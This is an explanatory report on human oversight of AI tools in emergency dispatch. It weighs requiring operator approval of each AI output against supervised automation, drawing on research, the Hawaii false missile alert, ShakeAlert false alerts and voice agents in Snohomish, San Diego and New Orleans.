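# Human oversight and consent in AI-assisted emergency control rooms

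## How an emergency control room works and where AI enters it

An emergency control room answers calls to an emergency number, such as 911 in the United States or 999 in Britain, and sends ambulances, fire crews or police. Americans call it a 911 center or an emergency communications center. Everyone working at its desks is an operator. The call-taker questions the caller and the dispatcher assigns crews, though in a small room one person may do both. Computers have helped operators for decades, mostly by storing what they type and showing where the vehicles are. More recently, some software has begun to interpret or answer calls.

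In *From 911 to Hospital*, an interview study with 25 US ambulance clinicians, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) use "AI" for systems that learn patterns from data and "automation" for systems that carry out a fixed procedure. They concede that the boundary is blurred, since some products combine learned parts with written rules. An output is anything an AI system produces that can affect the response, such as a line of transcript, a category or a place in a queue. An alert is an output warning that a given emergency is probably under way.

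### One call, from ringing to arrival

Someone who calls for emergency help first needs a person to answer, and many American cities cannot guarantee that. Control rooms are so short of staff that hundreds of thousands of callers wait on hold each year, according to Mother Jones' *America’s 911 system is in the throes of its own emergency* (2026).

Once connected, the call-taker asks where the neighbour is and what has happened, types both answers into the dispatch system, and then works through a protocol, a script in which each answer determines the next question. The questions include whether she is awake and whether she is breathing normally. The call-taker has to interpret the answers, and this takes much of the skill. For example, a caller who reports snoring may be describing the gasps that can follow a cardiac arrest, when the heart has stopped pumping.

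The dispatcher uses the caller's answers to set a priority. In their review of 18 studies, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, Lee, Kim and Chang (2026) note that this decision still depends on the dispatcher's experience. Ambiguous information can lead the dispatcher to set the priority too high, so that a crew rushes to someone who could have waited, or too low, so that a patient in danger has to wait.

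The dispatcher then picks a crew and sends it the details by radio and through a terminal in the vehicle. Hou and colleagues describe how paramedics use the drive to build a picture of the scene. Meanwhile, the call-taker stays on the line and tells the woman how to press on her neighbour's chest. When the crew arrives, its own assessment replaces the control room's. Police calls follow much the same sequence, in which a person answers, enters the information, sets the priority and sends an officer. In *Governing AI in emergency communications*, the police chief Christopher Ramos says he thinks this sequence has barely changed since the 1980s.

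Decision times vary with the call and the control room, and the steps overlap because a dispatcher can send a vehicle while questioning continues. The Welsh ambulance service's control centre at Cwmbran receives nearly 2,000 emergency medical calls a day, or roughly one every 45 seconds. In *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026) studied a team of two there, a critical-care clinician and an experienced allocator. Over a 12-hour shift, the pair watch the running list of all calls and pick out the incidents, about 15 a day, that warrant a field team with the skills and equipment of an intensive care unit. Wilson and colleagues refer to thousands of decisions in a shift, and even two thousand would leave the pair an average of about 20 seconds for each.

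The control room has obligations to more people than the caller and the operator. The patient has the most at stake and often cannot speak. The caller has to carry out instructions while frightened, and is usually disclosing somebody else's medical details. Other patients are also waiting, and an ambulance sent to one patient is no longer available to them. The operator has to decide whether to act on an AI output, and may have to account for that decision afterwards. The ambulance crew drives fast towards a scene it knows only from what the control room has passed on. The clinicians interviewed by Hou and colleagues worried about AI's reliability and its effect on privacy, but also about their professional autonomy and extra friction in work that can tolerate little of it.

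### Where the tools sit on that path

Transcription and translation come first, while the caller is still talking. CISA (2025), the US federal agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, describes tools that transcribe a call live, pick out keywords and show the call-taker a written alert to help identify the emergency. Some also automatically notify units outside the control room, such as real-time crime centers, where police monitor camera and sensor feeds.

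These tools can make awkward mistakes. In one of ten pilots organised by the European Emergency Number Association in 2024, a Czech control room tried a product on about 70 test calls. Some transcripts put parts of the conversation out of order, and some contained sentences that nobody had spoken (Gizikis and Lonergan, 2024, *AI Special Project Final Report*). The software also failed to recognise when Czech speakers turned a statement into a question by intonation alone. Current tools should do better than those of 2024, but an operator needs to be able to tell "she is breathing" from "is she breathing?"

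During the questioning, detection tools use the audio, the transcript or the operator's notes to estimate whether the patient has a particular condition. Of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed, 11 concerned recognising or classifying patients, and cardiac arrest was the most studied condition. Others graded chest pain or the severity of road injuries. Most of this work is still some way from use on live calls. A different but overlapping group of 11 studies built a model on past records and tested it only on data from the same source. Only two studies were randomised trials, one in Copenhagen and one in Sweden, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes.

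Ranking tools matter when there are more patients than ambulances. In one study in the review, a tool selected the highest-priority request from those waiting; in another, a tool sorted less urgent patients by risk when ambulances were short. A ranking error affects more than one person, because moving a patient up the list moves someone else down. Other tools help choose which vehicle to send. For example, one model predicts how long an ambulance will take, to help decide whether to send a drone with a defibrillator ahead of it.

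AI already talks to callers by itself on some non-emergency lines. In Snohomish County, Washington, people calling the non-emergency number about noise or fireworks could wait 10 to 15 minutes for one of the dispatchers who also take 911 calls. A voice assistant named Ava, made by the Seattle company Aurelian, now answers immediately and has handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The county is also piloting a second Aurelian product, Cora, on real 911 calls. Cora logs notes and addresses and shows the dispatcher reference questions for the emergency, which the dispatcher can ignore.

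Some alerts arrive without a caller. CISA lists gunshot detection by microphone and the monitoring of sensors and satellites. The protocol is of little use for these alerts because there is nobody to question. The operator has to look for other evidence or send a crew to check.

### Prior approval and supervision

These tools differ in what has to happen before an output changes anything. Under prior approval, an output has no effect until an operator accepts it. An example from just outside the control room is Watch Duty, a nonprofit wildfire app run by active and retired firefighters, dispatchers and other responders, whose volunteers follow fire-service radio. Google's *How Watch Duty is using Gemini to get wildfire alerts out faster* (2026) describes a night-time fire in Washington State in July 2026, when a tool built on Google's Gemini model transcribed the first radio dispatch and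 flagged it in under 30 seconds. The team verified the fire before sending residents a warning. Google's own figures support that extra step, because the tool still gets about 22% of words wrong on poor radio audio, down from 38%.

Under supervision, an output takes effect automatically while a person watches and can stop or reverse it. For example, software might reorder the list of waiting patients, and a dispatcher watching the list could return a patient to their earlier place.

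Ava is harder to classify. Nobody approves its replies in advance, so it does not operate under prior approval. If the software identifies a call as an emergency, it transfers the caller to a dispatcher immediately, and any caller can ask for a human. But these safeguards work only if the software recognises the emergency or the caller realises that the matter is serious enough to insist on a human. Full supervision would also require a person outside the call who follows it and can cut in.

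Intrado (2026), a large American supplier of 911 technology, states that AI may not send crews, close incidents or take "any real-world decision" unless a person has expressly authorised it. This policy is clear, but it is too strong as a description of the field. Ava makes a real-world decision on every call when it distinguishes emergencies from noise complaints.

An override is an operator's decision to act against an AI output. Compliance is the share of outputs that operators follow.

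### How often an alert is right

Whether either arrangement works depends partly on how accurate the outputs are, and a single accuracy figure can be very misleading. Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies of a given kind that the tool (or the operator) recognises. Specificity is the share of other calls that it correctly leaves unflagged. To judge an alert on the screen, an operator needs a third figure, the predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct. It depends heavily on how rare the emergency is.

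The Welsh numbers show how heavily an alert's predictive value depends on how rare the cases are. Suppose 15 of 2,000 calls in a day need a critical-care team, and a tool has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. It flags 12 of the 15, along with 5% of the remaining 1,985 calls, or about 99. Operators therefore see about 111 alerts, of which 12 are right, so the predictive value is about 11%. Raising the specificity to 99% cuts the false alerts to about 20 and raises the predictive value to about 38%, which means most alerts are still wrong.

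Those false alerts take up operators' time and attention under prior approval, but under supervision each one the watcher misses may send a crew to a patient who does not need it.

### Adoption in December 2026

It is hard to determine how many control rooms use any of this. The latest figure comes from a survey of 740 US emergency-communications professionals. *Survey* (Carey, 2026), a trade-press article, reports that 42% of 911 centers are using, piloting or evaluating AI. The respondents thought AI should start with routine tasks like transcription, translation and non-emergency calls, and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

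SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) appears to cover the same survey under a different headline, since the priorities match and the coverage appeared within a day. The gap between 42% and two-thirds presumably depends on what counts as exploring. SecurityInfoWatch attributes the research to APCO International, the professional association for emergency communications, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to control rooms. RapidSOS has an obvious interest in the result, and APCO has a smaller one because it agreed in 2026 to put its call protocols into an AI product from the firm GovWorx, as it announces in APCO International's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Communications*.

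The published summaries do not include how the researchers recruited their 740 respondents, and people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to respond. The 42% is a share of centres, but the respondents are individuals, and several could work at the same centre. The figure is probably best treated as a rough ceiling on actual use, since it includes centres that are only evaluating AI. Intrado wrote in June that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, which is hard to reconcile with that ceiling unless many of them use general-purpose tools on their own initiative or the two samples were very different.

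Much of the push for AI comes from the staffing shortage. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, drew on a symposium, four site visits and 14 interviews with 911 leaders, and called AI tools "essential, deployable solutions" for triage, transcription, translation and non-emergency calls. Lee and colleagues, relying on published studies, want real-world evaluation before any routine use. They differ partly because they have different tools in mind, and errors in a translation aid are much less serious than errors in a cardiac-arrest detector. But both include triage, and they disagree about whether it is ready for routine use.

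When AI is evaluated on real calls, the people on those calls may not know about it. Seattle's fire department used AI to analyse medical 911 calls for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026). The Basque control room in the 2024 European pilots instead tested transcription on 25 simulated calls, because it did not want to disrupt live ones and had privacy concerns about a cloud service.

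Two questions remain. Who must oversee an output, and does that person have to accept it before it takes effect? And whose consent does a control room need to test a tool on real emergencies if the patient is unconscious and the caller is busy trying to keep her alive?

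## The case for requiring an operator to approve each output

One answer to the first of those questions is that a trained person should have to accept anything an AI system produces before it changes who gets help, or how fast. This makes prior approval a general rule. It covers an alert that would send a crew, a ranking that would move a patient down the queue and a category that would lower a call's priority. It does not cover a live transcript, at least until other software acts on the text. Applied strictly, the rule would also cover Ava, the voice assistant in Snohomish County.

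People can accept that a tool is right more often than operators on average and still want an operator to approve each output. Their reasons are what the operator can hear, how much harm a mistake can do, who has to explain it, and what happens when the software fails.

### Who holds the view

Lee and colleagues come close to calling for operator approval of each output in their September 2026 review. They want dispatchers to keep the final decision and the authority to override, with fallback procedures for incomplete audio, system interruptions, low-confidence predictions and disagreements between the dispatcher and the model. Only the demand for a final decision implies that the output waits for the dispatcher, because a dispatcher who merely supervises the system can also override it.

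The Policing Project, a policing-reform group at New York University's law school, says people should always decide whether to send alternative responders, such as a mental-health team, in place of police. Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* proposes a similar rule for alerts from external AI systems. The alerts would appear in the dispatch software as data, and the control room's supervisors would decide whether to turn one into a call for service.

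The emergency-number associations lean the same way but do not go as far. April Heinze of the US National Emergency Number Association told the Independent Tribune, in *Emergency assistance*, that people reporting an emergency should still hear a reassuring and competent human voice. A control room could have a person answer every call and still let software reorder the queue unseen. The European association's *112 Day Recommendations* (2025) says AI has large potential but has had little impact so far. Gizikis and Lonergan report that the partners in the association's 2024 pilots asked for thorough testing before operational use, but a tool can be tested that way whether or not an operator must approve each output. Ramos, the police chief, wants human judgment at the centre of critical decisions, but also expects that dispatchers may come to supervise systems that handle the routine work.

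Some of the people who would approve AI outputs have also given their views. *Human Values for Responsible Decision-Support for Fire Services*, by Mioch, Aldewereld and Neerincx, describes ten group sessions with 40 Dutch fire-service employees, including 19 dispatchers, about AIDA, a decision aid that the Rotterdam region is developing. In one scenario, a building in the city centre is on fire and procedure requires two vehicles, but AIDA predicts that one will be enough. A new specialist, the Officer Digital Intelligence, checks the advice and passes it to the dispatcher. Participants thought this officer should reduce the dispatcher's workload but should not make decisions. When they discussed a second part of AIDA, which analyses video, some feared losing decision-making power to a system they could not understand. Dispatchers have an interest in keeping their authority, but they also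 know better than most people what the job involves.

### How well the arguments hold up

The most practical argument is that the operator hears things the software does not use. Only five of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed used call audio, while 11 used structured records. A call-taker who hears the patient talking in the background knows at once that her heart is beating, which a model working from typed answers cannot detect.

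One study in the review examined the errors of a cardiac-arrest detector already in use, which had a sensitivity of 84.5%, a specificity of 97.1% and a predictive value of 17.1%. Those figures imply about seven arrests and 35 alerts in every thousand calls. Six of the alerts would be correct and 29 false, and the tool would miss one arrest. An operator who must accept each alert could reject many of the 29 false alerts, but the missed arrest would produce no alert to approve. The misses often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or a language barrier, and a skilled listener matters most on these calls. This is a reason to have an operator who keeps listening and asking questions whatever the screen shows, which an approval step does not guarantee. The same report of normal breathing may also mislead the operator.

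A second argument for approval is that a wrong output can cause a death, which cannot be undone. Delay can kill too, and approval delays correct outputs along with wrong ones. Defenders can fairly reply that while an output waits, the control room works as it would have without the tool. In the Rotterdam scenario, two vehicles go until somebody agrees that one is enough. Nobody is worse off than before the tool was introduced, provided that operators have not become less careful because they expect it to warn them. However, a patient whose correct alert sat unread has still missed help the tool could have given her. The argument is therefore strongest for outputs that take help away, and weaker for those that only add it. Rankings do both at once, which is a reason for caution with them.

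Defenders also say that callers are owed a decision by someone who can answer for it. A family can ask an operator why their father waited 40 minutes, and the operator can give reasons, admit a mistake or face discipline. Software can do none of this. But putting someone's name on a decision does not make them able to answer for it. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), who reviewed twelve articles on oversight in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, warn that operators end up responsible for the consequences even as their involvement and understanding shrink. An experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026) gives this worry some support. Participants oversaw a system in which a drone crashed, and those without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had less to do with the crash than those who had one. An approver in that position could not answer the family's question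 well, and it would be unfair to treat the decision as theirs.

The weakest argument for requiring approval is that it keeps operators in practice, since an operator who never has to judge a call may be unable to do so when the system goes down. The Dutch work supports this concern. The design requirements in *Supporting Responsible Human-AI Cooperation for Emergency Responders* (Mioch, 2025) include extensive staff training in working without the AI and evaluating its advice. These requirements came from discussions with fire-service staff, however, not from measurements of lost skill, and a control room could provide the training whether or not it required approval. Clicking "accept" 35 times in a shift gives little practice in judging calls. Approval would exercise judgment only if the operator assessed the call before seeing the output, and few control rooms could do that on every call.

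### Meaningful human control

The question of what would make somebody properly answerable for an alert also arises for autonomous weapons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) worked out an answer for weapons and began to extend it to civilian systems such as self-driving cars. Governments and campaigners widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over lethal force, but nobody had a detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the easiest reading, that having a person somewhere in the loop is enough, because that person may lack information or real options, or may press a button by reflex when a light comes on.

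Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which a person controls an action if the process leading to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. They apply both ideas to a whole system of people, software and screens, and derive two necessary conditions.

The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Checking this means asking what the system would have done if the circumstances had been different. For example, an image classifier reliably told wolves from huskies, but it did so by looking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

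The second is tracing, which requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

Suppose a caller reports that her neighbour has collapsed and is snoring, and a cardiac-arrest alert appears on the call-taker's screen. To test whether the alert tracks cardiac arrest, we can ask whether it would have stayed off if the neighbour had only been asleep, and whether it would still have appeared if the caller had described the same breathing in halting English. The known misses on calls with language barriers make it doubtful that the alert would pass the second test. A detector that had learned to react to panic in callers' voices would have the same flaw as the wolf classifier, because it would correctly identify many arrests from a cue unrelated to the patient's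 condition.

Tracking also covers reasons. The control room wants a crew to reach a cardiac arrest quickly, but it may hesitate if the only free ambulance is going to a child who cannot breathe. The alert's threshold was set in advance and does not change when ambulances run out. An operator who has to accept the alert can take the child into account. The operator and the tool together may therefore track reasons that the tool alone would miss. This is probably the best philosophical support for prior approval.

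Tracing can fail even when somebody clicks "accept". Imagine that the supplier's engineers know the detector often misses patients whose callers report normal breathing, but assume that operators will catch these cases. The operators know that families will hold them responsible, but believe that no alert means no cardiac arrest. Neither group both understands the tool and feels answerable for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders and call the result a responsibility gap.

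Their account does not require a person to act at the moment of decision. Some critics of autonomous weapons insist on a human decision shortly before each attack. The two philosophers disagree, although they accept that the weapons of the time could not satisfy the tracking condition. They argue that people can exercise control from some distance in time and space if they understand the system and confine it to situations it can handle. One of their examples is the collision-avoidance system in aircraft, which pilots defer to by default in a split-second emergency but can override. Someone who wants an operator to approve every output must therefore also argue that the tool would fail to track the relevant reasons without an operator's decision on each call. This is quite plausible for a cardiac-arrest detector with a predictive value of 17%, but it would have to be shown for each tool.

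### What an accept button leaves open

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the overseer instead of the system. They treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold. The overseer needs causal power, which is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. The overseer also needs epistemic access, which is sufficient knowledge of the situation they are deciding about. The third condition is self-control, so that the overseer can choose any available course and follow it through. The fourth is fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other interests.

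A screen that reads "probable cardiac arrest" above two buttons, "accept" and "reject", can fail on every one of these conditions. The operator lacks causal power if "reject" has no meaningful effect, perhaps because the software has already committed a crew or the alert goes through automatically after a few seconds. Sterz and colleagues call such choices pseudo-options, as distinct from options that are real but unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason.

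An operator who is able to accept or reject an output may still lack the knowledge to judge it. She may not see the grounds for it, may have only seconds to consider it, or may never have learned that most of these alerts are wrong. Seeing the output first can also make her notice mainly the evidence that agrees with it. One remedy is to show the output only after she has formed her own view. Another is to make her think for a while before deciding, though people like such systems less. On a cardiac-arrest call, either remedy would use up time the patient needs.

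Self-control fails when the operator is exhausted at the end of a 12-hour shift, or when the work is too monotonous for anyone to stay focused. Speed alone does not rule out self-control, and Sterz and colleagues count hitting a stop button in a split second to save a worker from a robot as a real decision. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough, can weaken both self-control and knowledge.

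Paperwork and time pressure can weaken an operator's intention to oversee outputs properly, for example if she has to file a report every time she rejects an alert and her manager judges her on how quickly she finishes calls. Sterz and colleagues suggest that someone who expects to have no good explanation for an override may let the output stand. Lee and colleagues propose that control rooms document outputs, overrides and final decisions. Rejecting an output is no more work than accepting it if software logs both in the same way, but requiring a written justification only for rejections pushes operators towards accepting. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that design cannot eliminate ill will, but suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely.

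Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility as meeting the first three conditions together. By this definition, an operator whose "reject" button does nothing is not morally responsible for preventing the harm, even if preventing it is part of her job. They warn against reading this as a legal definition. All four conditions come in degrees, and they leave open how much is enough for a given setting. This is a problem for prior approval, because a control room can easily install the button and still not know whether it has oversight.

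### When the approver is wrong

Even an approver with real power and good intentions can make a terrible mistake. The best-known case did not involve AI. On 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency falsely warned the whole state by phone, television and radio that a ballistic missile was on its way. Wiley (2018) described the incident for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*.

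The night-shift supervisor decided to run an unannounced drill at the 8:00 a.m. shift change. The day-shift supervisor misunderstood who was taking part and so was not there to oversee it. At 8:05 three warning officers heard a recording over a speakerphone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but wrongly included the sentence "this is not a drill" in between. One officer later said he heard only that sentence. At 8:07 he chose the template for a live alert, and the software displayed "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" He clicked "yes". The other officers who heard the recording knew it was a drill, but they learned that he had sent a real alert only when his phone sounded a minute later. The agency cancelled further transmission at 8:12, but this did not remove the messages already on people's screens. It sent a correction over the same alerting systems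 at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

The approval step worked as designed but did not stop the false alert, because the officer was sure he wanted to send it. Wiley notes that the prompt had the same wording for tests and live alerts and gave no further chance to read the message. FCC staff could not interview the officer, so at that stage they could not rule out that he had known it was a drill and picked the wrong template. The commission's final report accepted that he had believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC’s final report on false missile alert cites human error*. The state's review, which the Office of the Governor of Hawaii summarised in *‘All Hazards’ report recommends major changes*, found fault with drill planning, confusing communication, inadequate software, and management and training.

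After the false alert, the agency required two credentialed officers to validate every alert and test. McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the FCC that requiring a second officer's sign-off would have prevented the false alert, since only one employee was mistaken. This seems right, and it is a good reply to the objection that approvers err, because a second approver can catch the first one's mistake.

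The second check would have worked in Hawaii because the colleagues had heard the recording themselves and drawn their own conclusion. Suppose each of two officers lets through one wrong output in ten. If they judge independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If the second officer relies on the first, one in ten still gets through. A second check also blocks more correct outputs. If each officer wrongly rejects one correct output in twenty, independently of the other, the pair will block almost one in ten.

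Second checks therefore suit some outputs much better than others. McGinnis recommended them for high-impact alerts that reach a significant share of the population. On an ordinary emergency call, usually only the call-taker has heard the caller. A second approver would have to rely on what the call-taker had typed or stop to play back the recording, which would delay help for a patient in cardiac arrest.

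## The case for letting some outputs take effect without prior approval

Waiting for approval can lead to deaths. When every operator is busy, an output that needs approval has no effect until someone is free, even if it is right. People who favour letting some outputs take effect immediately still want human supervision, and they would keep prior approval for cases where the check prevents more harm than the delay causes.

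Police lieutenant Tyler Jamison forecasts that software will eventually handle most dispatching, with dispatchers kept mainly for oversight and unusual cases. He concedes that software for recognising emotion in voices has been only 77% accurate, which is worrying on an emergency call. Albrecht, Braun and colleagues argue more generally, in *The Limits of Meaningful Human Control of AI in the Maritime Domain*, against requiring a person to approve the decisions of an otherwise autonomous system. If the person judges each decision properly, the system loses its speed, and if the person keeps up by accepting decisions unexamined, the control is no longer meaningful. Underwater vehicles are often out of contact and cannot wait for permission, and a caller is in much the same position when no operator is free to answer.

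Albrecht and colleagues accept looser oversight where testing has shown that the risk is low and there are no special ethical concerns. They think close human control is the only known remedy for responsibility gaps, and that software should only assist where such gaps are intolerable, as with weapons. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, similarly would let low-risk systems run under supervision but want a person involved in each decision at medium and high risk. They also admit that review can delay urgent medical decisions. Their scheme sorts tools mainly by the harm a wrong output could do, which suits control rooms poorly because a correct output that arrives late can do just as much harm there.

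### A rule that counts both kinds of harm

Suppose an alert could either send an ambulance at once or wait for an operator. Let p be the chance that the alert is right, B the benefit of acting now rather than after approval, and C the cost of acting on a false alert. Acting at once gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p, so it is better on average when

pB > (1 − p)C.

In one randomised trial, 17.8% of a cardiac-arrest detector's alerts were correct (p = 0.178), so there were about 4.6 false alerts (0.822/0.178) for each correct one. B therefore has to exceed about 4.6 times C, because one early start has to make up for all of those false alerts.

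B is easy to overestimate because it includes only the extra good done by starting before approval, not the whole value of treating the patient. Suppose, as an invented example, that each minute of delay cuts the patient's chance of survival by 8 percentage points. If an operator approves in 15 seconds, the delay lowers that chance by 2 points, and acting first is worthwhile only if false dispatches cause fewer than about one death per 230 false dispatches. If nobody is free for three minutes, the loss is 24 points, and the limit rises to about one death per 19 false dispatches. It could therefore be right to wait for approval when the control room is quiet, but to act on the same alert immediately when it is busy.

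The rule also assumes that the operator would have judged correctly. If operators accept half of the false alerts, approval stops only the other half, and B has to exceed only about 2.3 times C. If they accept every alert, approval only adds delay. Careless approval therefore strengthens the case for automation, but it is an equally good reason to improve the approval process.

### Earthquake warnings

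Earthquake early warning comes closest to clearly satisfying the rule. ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs for California, Oregon and Washington, estimates an earthquake's size and location within seconds so that phones can warn people before the shaking arrives. The system is automated, whether or not one calls it AI. Having a person review the estimate would use up most of the warning time, so B is nearly the whole value of the alert. C is usually small, because a person who takes cover for nothing loses a minute. USGS staff can cancel a mistaken alert and explain the error after it goes out.

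On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert warned of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. The system had misinterpreted data from five seismometers, and three of the stations were producing false readings, according to USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026). Phones sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, over 200 miles away. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that this was its first "through and through" false alert from a problem in the field, and that earlier errors had meant alerting too many people. Human error was to blame in October 2023, when a time-zone mix-up sent out a drill alert at 3:19 a.m. instead of 10:19, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026). In March 2026 the USGS detection system listed several more earthquakes that had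 not occurred, but these did not set off phones.

On 13 April 2026 a real magnitude 5.7 earthquake struck Lyon County, and ShakeAlert sent out a notification, according to ECNS's *5.7 magnitude earthquake hits U.S. state Nevada* (2026). SFist places the false December earthquake in the same county. If USGS had responded to the December error by requiring prior approval, the April warning would probably have come too late for the people closest to the earthquake.

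In June an alert for a magnitude 5.6 earthquake in Northern California reached Reno, more than 180 miles away, because the first estimate of its size was too high. Christie Rowe, who directs Nevada's seismological laboratory, said she would rather get an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered (Palma, 2026, *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans*). Her preference is sensible as long as false alerts stay rare enough that people still take cover.

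### Who sets B and C

Rowe was weighing a benefit and a drawback that would both fall on her. When an ambulance is sent, the patient in the alert benefits, but much of the drawback falls on whoever needs that crew next, who has no say. A supplier can estimate p from past calls, but it has no standing to decide how much delay to one patient is worth risking to help another. That decision belongs to the public body that answers for all the patients, which should take medical advice and publish its reasoning before something goes wrong. USGS had to explain itself afterwards, when members of Congress asked about the criteria that determine whether an alert goes out (*USGS Earthquake Alert Inquiry 12.10.25*, 2025, from Rep. Kevin Mullin's office).

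B also depends on staffing, because having too few operators slows approval, which raises B and makes automation look better. The San Diego County Sheriff's Office uses a voice agent on its non-emergency line but is also recruiting ten people to answer that line from home. The agent diverted almost 20% of calls from dispatchers in its first week, and the office expects to divert nearly half once the new team is in place (Figueroa, 2026, *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*). Anyone calculating B should therefore compare the tool with extra staff as well as with the existing queue.

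A shortage of operators raises B, the benefit of an early start, while a shortage of crews raises C, the harm from a false dispatch. The rule can also be written as p > C/(B + C), where p is the chance that the alert is right. If several ambulances are free and C is a fifth of B, acting first makes sense for any alert with more than a 17% chance of being right. If only one ambulance is left and C equals B, the alert needs a better than even chance. A control room may be short of both operators and crews, so software that simply acted faster whenever the room was busy could send the last ambulance to a false alarm.

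### Between approval and full automation

A control room can lower C by sending a crew provisionally. The ambulance sets off when the alert appears, the call-taker keeps asking questions, and the dispatcher recalls the crew if the answers rule out an arrest. A false alert then takes up a few minutes of driving instead of a whole trip. But at p = 0.178 the dispatcher would have to recall more than four crews in five, and crews might reasonably stop treating such calls as urgent. The dispatcher also needs time to make each recall and could recall a crew from a real arrest.

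With a veto window, the output takes effect after a set time, perhaps 20 seconds, unless an operator rejects it. This limits the delay however busy the room is. But silence may mean that operators agreed or that nobody looked, and the software has no way to detect the difference. When operators are too rushed to check, the system is in effect fully automated with a short delay. Defenders would say that automation is most needed then, which is true if operators are the only scarce resource.

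Another design lets software act alone only on alerts above a confidence threshold. The threshold applies to each alert separately, and an average of 17.8% may cover some alerts with a 60% chance of being right and many with a 5% chance. The stated confidence has to be accurate, so about 60% of the alerts marked 60% must turn out to be real emergencies in that control room's own calls. Somebody has to check this again if callers or scripts change. With a high threshold, most of the delayed patients would still be delayed.

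Software could also be free to raise a call's priority but never to lower it, since approval matters most when an output takes help away. Lezle, an AI agent in Craighead County, Arkansas, made the kind of mistake that this limit should prevent. At first it told some people reporting car crashes to file a report online, although the county sends an officer to every crash, according to Taylor in *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*. Upgrades still need to be few and mostly right, because they push other callers back and a high priority means little if software upgrades a third of all calls.

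### San Diego County's non-emergency line

The San Diego agent, called Hyper, went into service in March 2026. It answers only the non-emergency line, which receives 1,200 to 1,800 calls a day, but the dispatchers it relieves also answer 911. On its own, it can ask what the caller needs, give information, text a link, transfer the call to another agency, or reorder the queue. Captain Nathan Rowley, who runs the communications centre, told the trade outlet Government Technology that someone reporting a car break-in might once have waited behind 10 to 14 callers with routine enquiries, and that Hyper can now move them up.

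The new agent marketed by Motorola Solutions passes a call to the 911 operators' queue if it detects an emergency such as a crime in progress, if it cannot determine how to respond, or if the caller asks for a person. Callers who ask for a person still have to wait. According to the company, an earlier keyword system mistook "fireworks" for "fire". That error was safer than missing a real emergency.

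The launch was careful. According to Police1, staff spent six months on testing and training, supplied tens of thousands of recorded calls and tried to confuse the agent. They then let it answer live calls for five minutes, then ten, then a few hours, while people watched and could step in. It began running around the clock only after it had handled the 12 busiest hours of the day. Staff were less well prepared than the software. Some dispatchers worried that they needed the AI's permission to send a deputy, which is fairly alarming because the system is supposed to leave people in charge.

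Early results on waiting times are encouraging. On one day in March, callers whom the system passed to dispatchers waited an average of 128 seconds, compared with 211 on the same day a year earlier. Rowley later said that waits had halved. But one day is weak evidence, and shorter waits do not show how often the system treats an emergency as routine, which matters more for deciding whether it should act alone.

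### New Orleans's duplicate crash calls

New Orleans uses software to screen some 911 calls about car crashes. A rush-hour crash can produce hundreds of calls about the same event. The Orleans Parish Communication District (OPCD), which runs the control room, has used the tool, made by the company Carbyne, since autumn 2023. OPCD's *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026), a reply to misleading headlines in August, says the tool screens a call only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already on record. The tool asks whether the caller is reporting that crash. Anything other than "yes", in any language, returns the caller to the queue for a person. Callers who say yes hear that 911 knows about the crash, and that they should stay on the line if they were involved or have something to add and may otherwise hang up. OPCD told Fox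 News that the tool cannot end a call, send a crew or decide how urgent a call is.

If every operator is busy when the tool answers, nobody is free to supervise it, so OPCD relies on the narrow conditions set beforehand and on audits afterwards. Its staff reviewed every call the tool handled in the first three months and found no errors of either kind. Carbyne says the tool handled more than 3,500 events in one 90-day period. If the audit covered about that many calls, the true error rate could still be up to about one in 1,200, or some three mistakes a quarter. OPCD also says that the tool handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about a single crash, according to IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls*. This shows how much work the tool saves, but not how many of those callers were really calling about something else.

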